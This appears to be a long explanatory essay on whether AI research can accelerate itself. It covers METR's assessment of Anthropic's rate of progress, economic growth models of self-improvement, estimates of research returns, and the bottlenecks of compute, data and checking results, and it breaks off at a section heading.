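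The strongest evidence for a change came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining test scores, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. Their main evidence was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, including scores for three models that the company had not released. The estimate depends heavily on the method:

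| Method | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, with the newest unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without those models | 1.7 times |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times |
| Lowest and highest results from different analyses of the benchmarks | 1.1 and 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

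The second row comes from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and the third and fourth come from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The lower figure with other companies' models may mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Infobae also reports METR's caution that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

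METR is confident that the change did not come from faster growth in training compute. New data, hiring or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR thinks they can't explain why it lasted. Its best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the present speed-up. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the increase. On METR's central figures, then, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, slightly short of doubling it.

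Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which is a modest reason to trust the conclusion. The evidence that the pace has risen is stronger than the evidence for why, because the rise shows up in test scores, while the explanation depends on METR's judgement of unpublished evidence.

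The assessment also helps explain why outsiders saw so little. Naam and Epoch had only public information, and the three new models finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at released models could still argue that the rate of progress hasn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

On 10 November Anthropic changed its position and said in a company filing that it had now met its safety policy's threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress (according to Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy counts expected as well as observed progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take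 part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The filing therefore doesn't show that AI had doubled the pace by November. The scores in METR's assessment fit a line that became about twice as steep around October 2025, which would mean that progress sped up and then held steady. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the line would keep getting steeper. Three new models in four months are too few to distinguish between the two.

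## Under what conditions does self-improvement accelerate?

For progress to keep speeding up, each improvement in AI has to raise the rate of further improvement by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Economists usually describe the feedback with one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If A doubles, the rate of progress stays the same when r is 0, doubles when r is 1 and quadruples when r is 2.

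Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year:

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A after 6 months | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| A after 1 year | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| A after 1.9 years | 2.2 | 2.6 | 20 |
| A after 1.99 years | 2.2 | 2.7 | 200 |
| Length of the first three doublings | 1.7, 2.3 and 3.3 years | 1.4 years each | 12, 6 and 3 months |

With r = 2, A reaches infinity after exactly two years. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If r is below 1, A keeps growing but each doubling takes longer. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called singular growth. With r = 1.2 and the same k, A does not reach infinity until year 10.

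Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This corresponds most naturally to r = 1. If a system that is 10 percent more intelligent also improves 10 percent faster, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. Machines would eventually pass any human level, but the growth rate would never rise. For the growth rate to keep rising on its own, either design capacity must increase more than proportionately or rounds of improvement must get shorter.

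In 2013 Yudkowsky framed the problem as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra ability a mind gains when it applies its existing ability to improving itself. He drew on evidence from chess programs, human evolution and economic growth. According to Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he concluded that an intelligence explosion would last "months or years, or days or seconds". Such a wide range leaves most of the question open, and later researchers have tried to estimate r from data on AI.

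### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Most of them start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how r follows from it. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. Lambda (λ) accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers would double progress if λ were 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6, because some researchers pursue the same ideas and all have to coordinate. Beta (β) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve by 24 percent.

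With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so progress slows. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to population growth, which kept supplying more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the compute available (C) multiplied by how efficiently software uses it, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

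dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

So r = 1 + λ − β, and progress accelerates without extra compute if λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who would make 1.52 times as much progress if ideas were no harder to find. But ideas are now 1.32 times as hard to find, so the growth rate rises by 15 percent. If the two values were swapped, it would fall by 13 percent.

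Human population growth may be an earlier example of this kind of acceleration. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years, the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. His equations imply an infinite population at a finite date. They described a very long period well, but population growth has slowed since the 1960s, so a long record of fitting the data doesn't guarantee that a model of this kind will continue to hold.

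The derivation may also underestimate acceleration, because doubling A doubles the number of researchers without making them cleverer. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and notes that AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. He therefore treats the model as something of a lower bound, though he acknowledges that nobody has yet modelled the growth of intelligence itself.

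### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate the ratio between them. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the extra research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both double every year, the ratio is 1. If the ratio is above 1, fully automated research would accelerate.

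*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses evidence of this kind to argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) is more cautious. Its estimates of the returns for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models fall on both sides of 1, with considerable probability above it, but the data on research inputs and outputs are poor.

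Davidson and Houlden estimate that the ratio is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for the compute that experiments need. They call this ratio r. It is different from the exponent in the growth equation, although both have their threshold at 1. They put the probability that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 60 percent. That figure follows largely from their assumption that the ratio was equally likely to fall anywhere in the range on a logarithmic scale, since 58 percent of the range lies above 1 on that scale.

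Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when AI systems can do all of a company's AI research. Thirty equally capable systems replace each human researcher, and each thinks 30 times as fast, so the amount of research labour rises 900-fold. Compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. They estimate that software would immediately start to improve 2 to 32 times as fast as before, with a median of 8. They base this partly on a survey of five AI researchers, who thought such a workforce would make overall progress 2 to 20 times as fast.

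Their main results are probabilities that a burst of software progress would match several years of recent AI progress:

| Years of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 | about 20% | about 10% |

Even the smaller burst would be dramatic, since three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT. But a burst of that size doesn't require any acceleration after the initial jump. If software kept improving eight times as fast, it would make eight years of progress in one year. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of all AI progress, so this equals four years of overall progress.

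The later acceleration is gentle in their equations. A 900-fold increase in labour speeds up progress eightfold, which implies that progress rises with roughly the 0.3 power of labour. If the ratio is 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 3 percent less time than the last. After ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, progress would be only about 40 percent faster than just after the jump. With a ratio of 3.6, it would be about 4.5 times as fast. Both figures ignore the simulation's limit on how good software can get. In this model, automating the research therefore matters more than whether the ratio is slightly above or below 1.

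Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast, might be more than 10 times as fast, and would not be 30 times as fast without a completely new approach to AI. They trust this broad conclusion but say that nobody should trust the exact numbers. The conclusion seems a fair reading of their model, but it depends on their estimate of the initial speed-up, which rests largely on interviews and guesswork.

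### Is the loop strong enough today?

All these estimates assume that AI does the research by itself. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the feedback is while people still do much of the work. They break the loop into three responses and multiply them:

1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have recently roughly tripled every year, so they set this at 1.
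2. The response of research effort to AI capability is how much more research gets done when the best model gains one point on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Recent experience suggests about 9 percent, or 0.09.
3. The response of capability to efficiency is how many points better algorithms add. They estimate it at 6.5, which means that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

A self-sustaining acceleration requires a product greater than 1. These figures give 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

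Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points to the next model's score. If each point raises research effort by 9 percent, effort rises by 47 percent. But ideas have become harder to find, and with a return to research of 1, effort has to double to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. Growth would therefore slow unless companies also added people or chips. To keep growth steady without them, each point would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so on this calculation Anthropic would have reached that threshold if switching from the older model to the newer one had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

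The 9 percent comes from a very rough comparison. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about 4 times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even an accurate figure would overstate the effect on research as a whole, which also needs compute.

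Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If productivity grew 1.1-fold over the first eight points and 3.6-fold over the last eight, the average would still be about 9 percent a point, but each of the last eight points would have added 17 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

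The other two numbers are uncertain as well. Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from 1.5-fold a year, for the early stage of training in small models, to tenfold a year for the whole process. If the other inputs stay the same, the product changes as follows:

| Assumption | Product |
|---|---|
| The figures above | 0.6 |
| AI made staff 2 times as productive, not 4 | 0.3 |
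| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 0.2 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.2 |

Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing faster but efficiency isn't, the return to research is below 1. Finally, the 6.5 comes from the relationship between a model's score and its training compute, assuming that doubling efficiency is worth as much as doubling compute. Better algorithms seem to help large training runs more than small ones, so they may add less when compute stops growing.

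The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop is below the threshold, and no evidence that it will stay there. A product of 0.6 is also compatible with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, because feedback too weak to keep accelerating progress can still make it faster.

### Loops through chips and money

Besides improving algorithms, AI can speed up its own development by increasing the available compute. AI systems can help design better chips, and AI companies can spend their earnings on more of them. An acceleration that depended on this growth in compute wouldn't be self-sustaining in the sense used so far, but it could change the world just as much.

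Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* roughly estimates the odds that each loop would be enough to sustain an acceleration by itself: 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The loops also help one another. In a version of their model that includes economic growth, Cunningham and colleagues add up the strengths of the loops and compare the total with 1, the threshold for acceleration. If the software loop contributes 0.6, the others need to contribute only 0.4. Nobody has good estimates of how much the others contribute, and they would work more slowly because building chip factories takes longer than changing code.

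Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, worked out a general condition for such growth in a network of research sectors, where progress in one sector makes research in others more productive and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they assumed that AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The simulated economy reached a mathematical singularity within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks, provided that task automation advanced fast enough.

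The 5 percent is a modest assumption, but the simulation also assumes that software research is fully automated, which is a large one. The result therefore shows what might follow if AI could do all software research, and is not a prediction that growth will become infinite by the early 2030s. It does suggest that an AI system good only at software research could have effects far beyond software, if even a little automation elsewhere passes the gains on.

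### A reproduction number for improvements

An infectious disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case on average. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies this idea to improvements in AI. His reproduction number is:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. Chi (χ) is the share of that benefit that survives review, testing and training and reaches the next system. Sigma (σ) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Suppose a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2. Then R is 0.75, and the effect of an improvement shrinks to three quarters of its size each time it goes round the loop. If the company gets better at using what its AI systems produce and χ rises to 0.8, R becomes 1.2 and the effect grows, even if the systems have not become any more capable.

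Burtsev notes that his threshold is closely related to one that Cunningham and colleagues found independently. Both compare the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. Cunningham and colleagues define terms that people can estimate from spending and test scores, but nobody has yet measured Burtsev's. His model adds the delay before an improvement leads to better research, and it separates the speed of progress from the strength of the feedback. More researchers or more money speed everything up, but in his basic model they leave R unchanged, because they speed up the exhaustion of good ideas as much as the discovery of new ones.

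He illustrates this with scenarios in which AI would reach human level in 24 years without any feedback, a figure he based loosely on surveys of experts:

| Feedback | Years to human level | Further years to a superhuman level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| R always below 1 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| R slightly above 1 for a while | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| R far above 1 for a while | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose these values to show different kinds of behaviour, not to predict dates. Feedback affects the second interval much more than the first, so two worlds could reach human-level AI at fairly similar times and then differ enormously in how long superintelligence takes to follow. In every scenario R eventually falls below 1, because he assumed that each approach to AI has a limit and that research gets harder as the limit comes closer. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit and start another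 burst.

Several companies can also cross the threshold together when none has crossed it alone. If two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published papers, former employees and products, their combined R is 1.1. Measuring R inside one company could therefore miss a self-amplifying process across the industry.

### How long each round takes

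The delay in Burtsev's model limits how fast improvements can multiply. If R is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to improve research, the effect can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, regardless of effort. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this kind of delay can rule out singular growth.

The equation dA/dt = k × A^r treats improvement as continuous, so every gain immediately speeds up the next. In reality, a better training method doesn't help build the next model until someone has trained a system with it. If the gains in the r = 2 example feed back only once a year, A rises each year by half the square of its value at the start of that year. After two years, when the continuous version reaches infinity, A is about 2.6. After six years it is about 53,000. A still outgrows any exponential curve, but it is finite at every date.

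Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that a process made of separate steps has singular growth only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period.
- The gains add up to infinity.

Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. At the time, engineers doubled the speed of computers about every two years. If AI systems took over this work, each doubling would also make them think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long. The doublings would take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into 4 years.

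Infinitely many steps of self-improvement can finish by a fixed date only if the steps shrink fast enough. If they last 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so only finitely many are complete by any date. If they last 1 year, then a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth of a year and so on, they all fit into about 20 months. The size of the gains matters much less. Gains can get smaller from step to step, as long as their total has no ceiling, but even enormous gains can't make up for steps that shrink too slowly.

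Any minimum length for a step therefore makes singular growth impossible. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no step can take less than a month. After 4 years, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start, rather than infinitely fast. A year later they are about 262,000 times as fast, and from then on their speed increases about 4,000-fold every year. This growth is exponential, with no singularity, but it would still be fast enough to alarm people living through it.

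The generation time seems almost certain to have some minimum. Ord points out that an agent might revise its scaffold in seconds, while better methods for the main training run take months to develop and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, and the record of self-improving scaffolds supports his view that these loops soon run out of things to improve. He expects growth to be exponential at first, at the pace of human research, and then to speed up as automation shortens the generation time. Growth would then settle into a much faster exponential and finally level off.

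So the singularity in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues is best read as a sign that growth would become very fast until something outside the model limited it. Davidson and Houlden examined part of this problem for software by testing a version of their model in which some of the progress goes into shortening training runs. Their broad conclusion didn't change.

The generation time is easy to confuse with the doubling time. If a company releases a model every six months, and each model is at first 2 times and later 16 times as efficient as the last, the doubling time falls from six months to six weeks, but the generation time is still six months. Ord shows that a shrinking doubling time indicates faster-than-exponential growth, but that only a shrinking generation time can produce singular growth.

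### What should A measure?

The value of r depends on what A measures. For example, the strength of chess programs has risen in roughly a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players, so r is about 0 if A is the Elo rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and a program that gains 100 points a year multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8 every year. If A is those odds, it grows exponentially and r = 1.

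AI progress in general has the same problem. Epoch's index has grown steadily in points. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, which turns the same scores into exponential growth. So one person may report linear progress and another exponential progress from the same data.

Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of scale. If a quantity reaches infinity at a certain date, so does its logarithm, so switching between the two doesn't change whether growth is singular. The product that Cunningham and colleagues calculate also wouldn't change if Epoch doubled every score. Better algorithms would add twice as many points, but each point would be worth half as much research, so the product would still be about 0.6. But whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on the scale. This is a good reason to define acceleration in terms of algorithmic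 efficiency, since an amount of compute has natural units.

A more serious difficulty is that a measure can go to infinity without the system becoming superintelligent. One such measure is the average number of tasks of some kind that a system completes before it makes a mistake. This is 100 at 99 percent reliability, 1,000 at 99.9 percent, and infinite at 100 percent. A system that never made a mistake in filing tax returns would have an infinite score, but that would only show that it was very good at filing tax returns. Ord makes this point about METR's time horizon. An agent with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at tasks like those in METR's tests, but it might still be bad at learning new skills or having original ideas.

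Even unlimited algorithmic efficiency might not be enough, because present training methods work best when a program can check the answers. Abundant computing power might bring little progress where nobody has a reliable test. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, so mathematics and programming could advance rapidly while messier work progresses slowly.

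People also disagree about what intelligence is. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, argues that it is how efficiently a system acquires new abilities, rather than the collection of abilities it has. By that definition, a model that can do more because its developers trained it on more data is no more intelligent. Under either definition, the claim that an intelligence explosion would leave machines far better than people at everything depends on how closely the ability to do AI research is tied to other abilities.

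### Why a few years of data can't settle it

Suppose researchers agreed on a measure, A, and saw it grow by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the monthly rate kept rising by 10 points, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. It would increase more than a thousandfold in a year but never reach infinity, so the growth would not be singular, even though the first few months look like the start of singular growth. Ord explains that singular growth depends on the whole course of the process, because slow growth could speed up later and returns that look explosive now could fall before the explosion gets far.

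Economists avoid this problem by assuming, without any guarantee, that r is constant, so that one good estimate is enough to predict what will happen. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger as AI takes on more research tasks, while in Burtsev's model it weakens as good ideas run out. Both could be right about different periods. An estimate above 1 is evidence for an explosion and an estimate below 1 is evidence against it, but either is weak evidence without some idea of how r will change.

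The differences are also small at first. In the opening example, the curve for r = 2 is only 5 percent above the curve for r = 0.5 after six months, although it reaches infinity eighteen months later. Measurements of AI progress are nowhere near accurate enough to detect a 5 percent gap, as the wide range in METR's assessment of Anthropic shows. A faster pace could also come from more chips or staff instead of feedback. And a loop that had only just crossed the threshold would at first be almost impossible to distinguish from ordinary progress.

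## What could stop the acceleration early?

AI research could pass the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration and then fall back below it a few rounds later if it ran short of good ideas, chips for experiments, or reliable ways to check results. Some critics think it is a mistake to expect a machine to keep raising its own intelligence at all. Most of the obstacles they describe are real, so much of the disagreement is about how far AI would get before reaching them.

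### Ideas get harder to find

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip of a given size doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), an article in The Register on an earlier version of the study, puts the fall in research productivity at about 6.8 percent a year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in every area they examined.

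Whether progress is getting harder depends on how it is measured. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that after 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did. By that standard, each researcher achieves far more than before. But doublings are the right unit for self-improvement, because each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

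The best reply is also based on this: AI labour can grow faster than the difficulty does. An 18-fold rise in the number of researchers takes about 42 years at 6.8 percent a year. Density doubled about 21 times in that period, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. Chips became denser at a steady pace because the researchers were people. If they had been programs that doubled in number whenever density did, there would have been far more of them than the work required, and progress would have sped up.

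Research on AI software seems to give much poorer returns than research on chips did. Recent estimates centre on roughly one doubling of efficiency for each doubling of research effort, compared with about five doublings of density for chips, so the reply might fail for software. Cunningham and colleagues add that agents may soon run out of easy optimisations. A company could then see a burst of progress that looked like the start of an explosion but ended within months.

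Companies' internal figures on efficiency and research effort would do much to settle whether research is getting harder as fast as effort is growing, but companies don't publish them. If effort, including the work of agents, rose tenfold and efficiency grew no faster than before, the rising difficulty would be cancelling out the added effort.

### Experiments need compute

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. Hiring more researchers doesn't help if all the chips are busy. A simple formula shows how severe this limit could be:

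R = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/E)

R is research effort, L is research labour and E is the compute available for experiments, all set to 1 at today's level. If E stays at 1, ten times the labour gives only 1.8 times the research effort, a hundred times gives 1.98, and even unlimited labour gives no more than 2. Similarly, if every project spent half its time on thinking and half on experiments, instant thinking would only halve the total time.

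In this formula, labour and compute are complements, meaning that a shortage of one limits what the other can do. If they were substitutes, enough of one could make up for a lack of the other. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson uses a more general version:

R = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one input replaces the other. The first formula is the case where ρ is −1. With E still fixed at 1, research effort changes as follows:

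| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

Davidson reports that economists' estimates for labour and capital in other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. A value of −0.4, one estimate for American manufacturing, would cap research at less than six times its present pace. He expects a value between −0.2 and 0 for AI. The economists studied cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, but automation could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measured the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. A cleverer researcher can choose better experiments and stop the bad ones early, which has no obvious parallel in factory work.

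These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figures, but they don't establish the right value for AI. Davidson's range depends partly on his judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a maximum speed-up below 10 is implausible. He put the chance of a very large software explosion, in which software alone raises effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year, at 10 to 40 percent.

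### Can researchers replace chips?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute between labour and compute. If chips become cheaper relative to salaries and a company responds by buying much more compute per employee, the two are probably substitutes. The elasticity of substitution measures the size of this response. Labour and compute are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, neither can replace the other.

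One study used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute was measured in raw calculations, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, so the two looked like strong substitutes. The elasticity was −0.10 when compute was measured by the number of "near-frontier" experiments, which are close in size to the largest training runs. The study's theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the result was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and compute perfect complements.

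The results differ because the price of a calculation fell while the largest models grew. Calculations became much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies bought far more of them per employee. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose relative to salaries, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as if they couldn't do without them.

The data were too poor to show which measure was right. The headcounts included staff who did no research, and some of the wages came from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training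 runs took 10 percent. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the error would do little harm, but an error that changed over the decade could have distorted both results.

Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1 and compute stays fixed, an explosion can happen only if each advance makes the next one easier to find. In that case, human researchers could have set one off without AI. An elasticity of exactly 1 imposes no hard limit, but extra labour would still add relatively little. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. Ten times the labour would then give only about 2.2 times the research effort, and all of the paper's estimates of the returns to research would fall below the threshold for acceleration.

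The main reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can test twice as many models of a given ability. In the first formula, if L and E both rise to 10, R rises to 10 instead of 1.8. But better algorithms also let a company train a more capable model, so the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning those that are large compared with the best model, stays the same. Forethought answers that progress in algorithms didn't slow down over the past decade, even though near-frontier experiments became scarcer because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. This is useful evidence, though the number of researchers also grew, which may have hidden some of the effect of that scarcity.

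The reply therefore depends on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. They may not, since better algorithms seem to help large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or compute, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of compute, raising quality from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising quality further to 1,000 adds nothing. But researchers may have found algorithms that help large runs most because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for different ones.

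A company could test this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then checking which of their discoveries still worked in a full-sized training run. That would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead, or at least asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

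### Data and unclear results

Some progress that people credit to algorithms may come from better training data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of it does. Other researchers think that better algorithms mainly let models learn more from the data they have. If Millidge is right, a million AI programmers would soon need more good training examples. Developers can probably gain only once from filtering poor text out of training data, but they can keep producing new problems with automatic scoring, and AI systems could help write them. Researchers could separate the two causes by training an old design on new data and a new design on old data, then comparing the results.

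Automatic scoring is much harder outside subjects such as mathematics and programming. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that much useful information never reaches the training data because people don't put it into words. An experienced researcher may sense that a result is too good to be true without being able to explain why. Model collapse is a smaller worry because developers can keep their old data, but avoiding it doesn't give a model this kind of judgement.

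In AI research, a faster kernel is much easier to check than a new architecture, which may need a large training run. The difficulty of checking seems more likely to slow self-improvement than to stop it, because a company eventually learns how good its new model is. If AI-made improvements were still mostly faster kernels and better settings after several more generations of models, that would be strong evidence that checking had become the limit on progress.

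### Uneven progress

AI may also improve only some parts of its own development, and by Amdahl's law the remaining parts then limit the total gain. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a kernel that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI becomes useful for whatever is holding progress back.

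Tasks that only people can do cause the same problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of interdependent tasks, with a human-only share that shrinks as the technology improves. As a rough estimate from Amdahl's law, research would be 10 times as fast if people still had to do 10 percent of the original work and AI did the rest instantly. Cheaper AI can't raise that figure, but AI that reduced the human share to 1 percent would raise it to 100. So running more copies of the same system may help little, while a modest increase in what the system can do may help a lot. The paper's model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments.

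Companies can sometimes avoid a bottleneck instead of removing it. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of Indian drug companies in the 1990s, which got round the West's expensive research and development by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture drugs. Changing the industry still took them years of trial, regulation and adaptation. AI could likewise find a way to do research that needs less human judgement, but people might take a while to trust it.

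The results could also be uneven, because the feedback needs only narrow capabilities. It could accelerate without producing Good's machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Cunningham and colleagues reply that narrow progress might lead to broader capabilities. An AI system trying to improve a benchmark score could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples or keeps learning after release. If LeCun is right that human-level intelligence needs a different design, such a system might find that design too. Nobody has shown that optimising a score leads to discoveries of this kind. If the newest models improved on tests with clear answers but hardly at all on messy work, that would suggest optimising a score doesn't lead to such discoveries.

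### Money, power and waiting

If software progress can't accelerate without more compute, companies have to keep buying chips and building data centers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Falling prices cover only part of this growth. A company that started at $100 billion a year and tripled its spending annually would be spending $8.1 trillion a year after four years, more than a quarter of US annual output. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that he can't commit to a trillion dollars of compute a year for 2027, because the company would go bankrupt if demand arrived a year late.

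Besides money, the constraints include local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Power plants and new kinds of chip-making machine also take time to build.

Higher earnings from better AI could pay for more chips, and better software could get more out of existing ones, but concrete would take just as long to set, and many physical experiments would take just as long to run. Even if an AI system designs an Alzheimer's drug quickly, researchers still have to wait to see whether patients taking it decline more slowly. Such delays are a strong objection to the idea that AI could transform the whole economy overnight. They are a weaker objection to rapid progress in software, where the longest unavoidable wait is usually for a training run of weeks or months.

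### Chollet and the rest of civilisation

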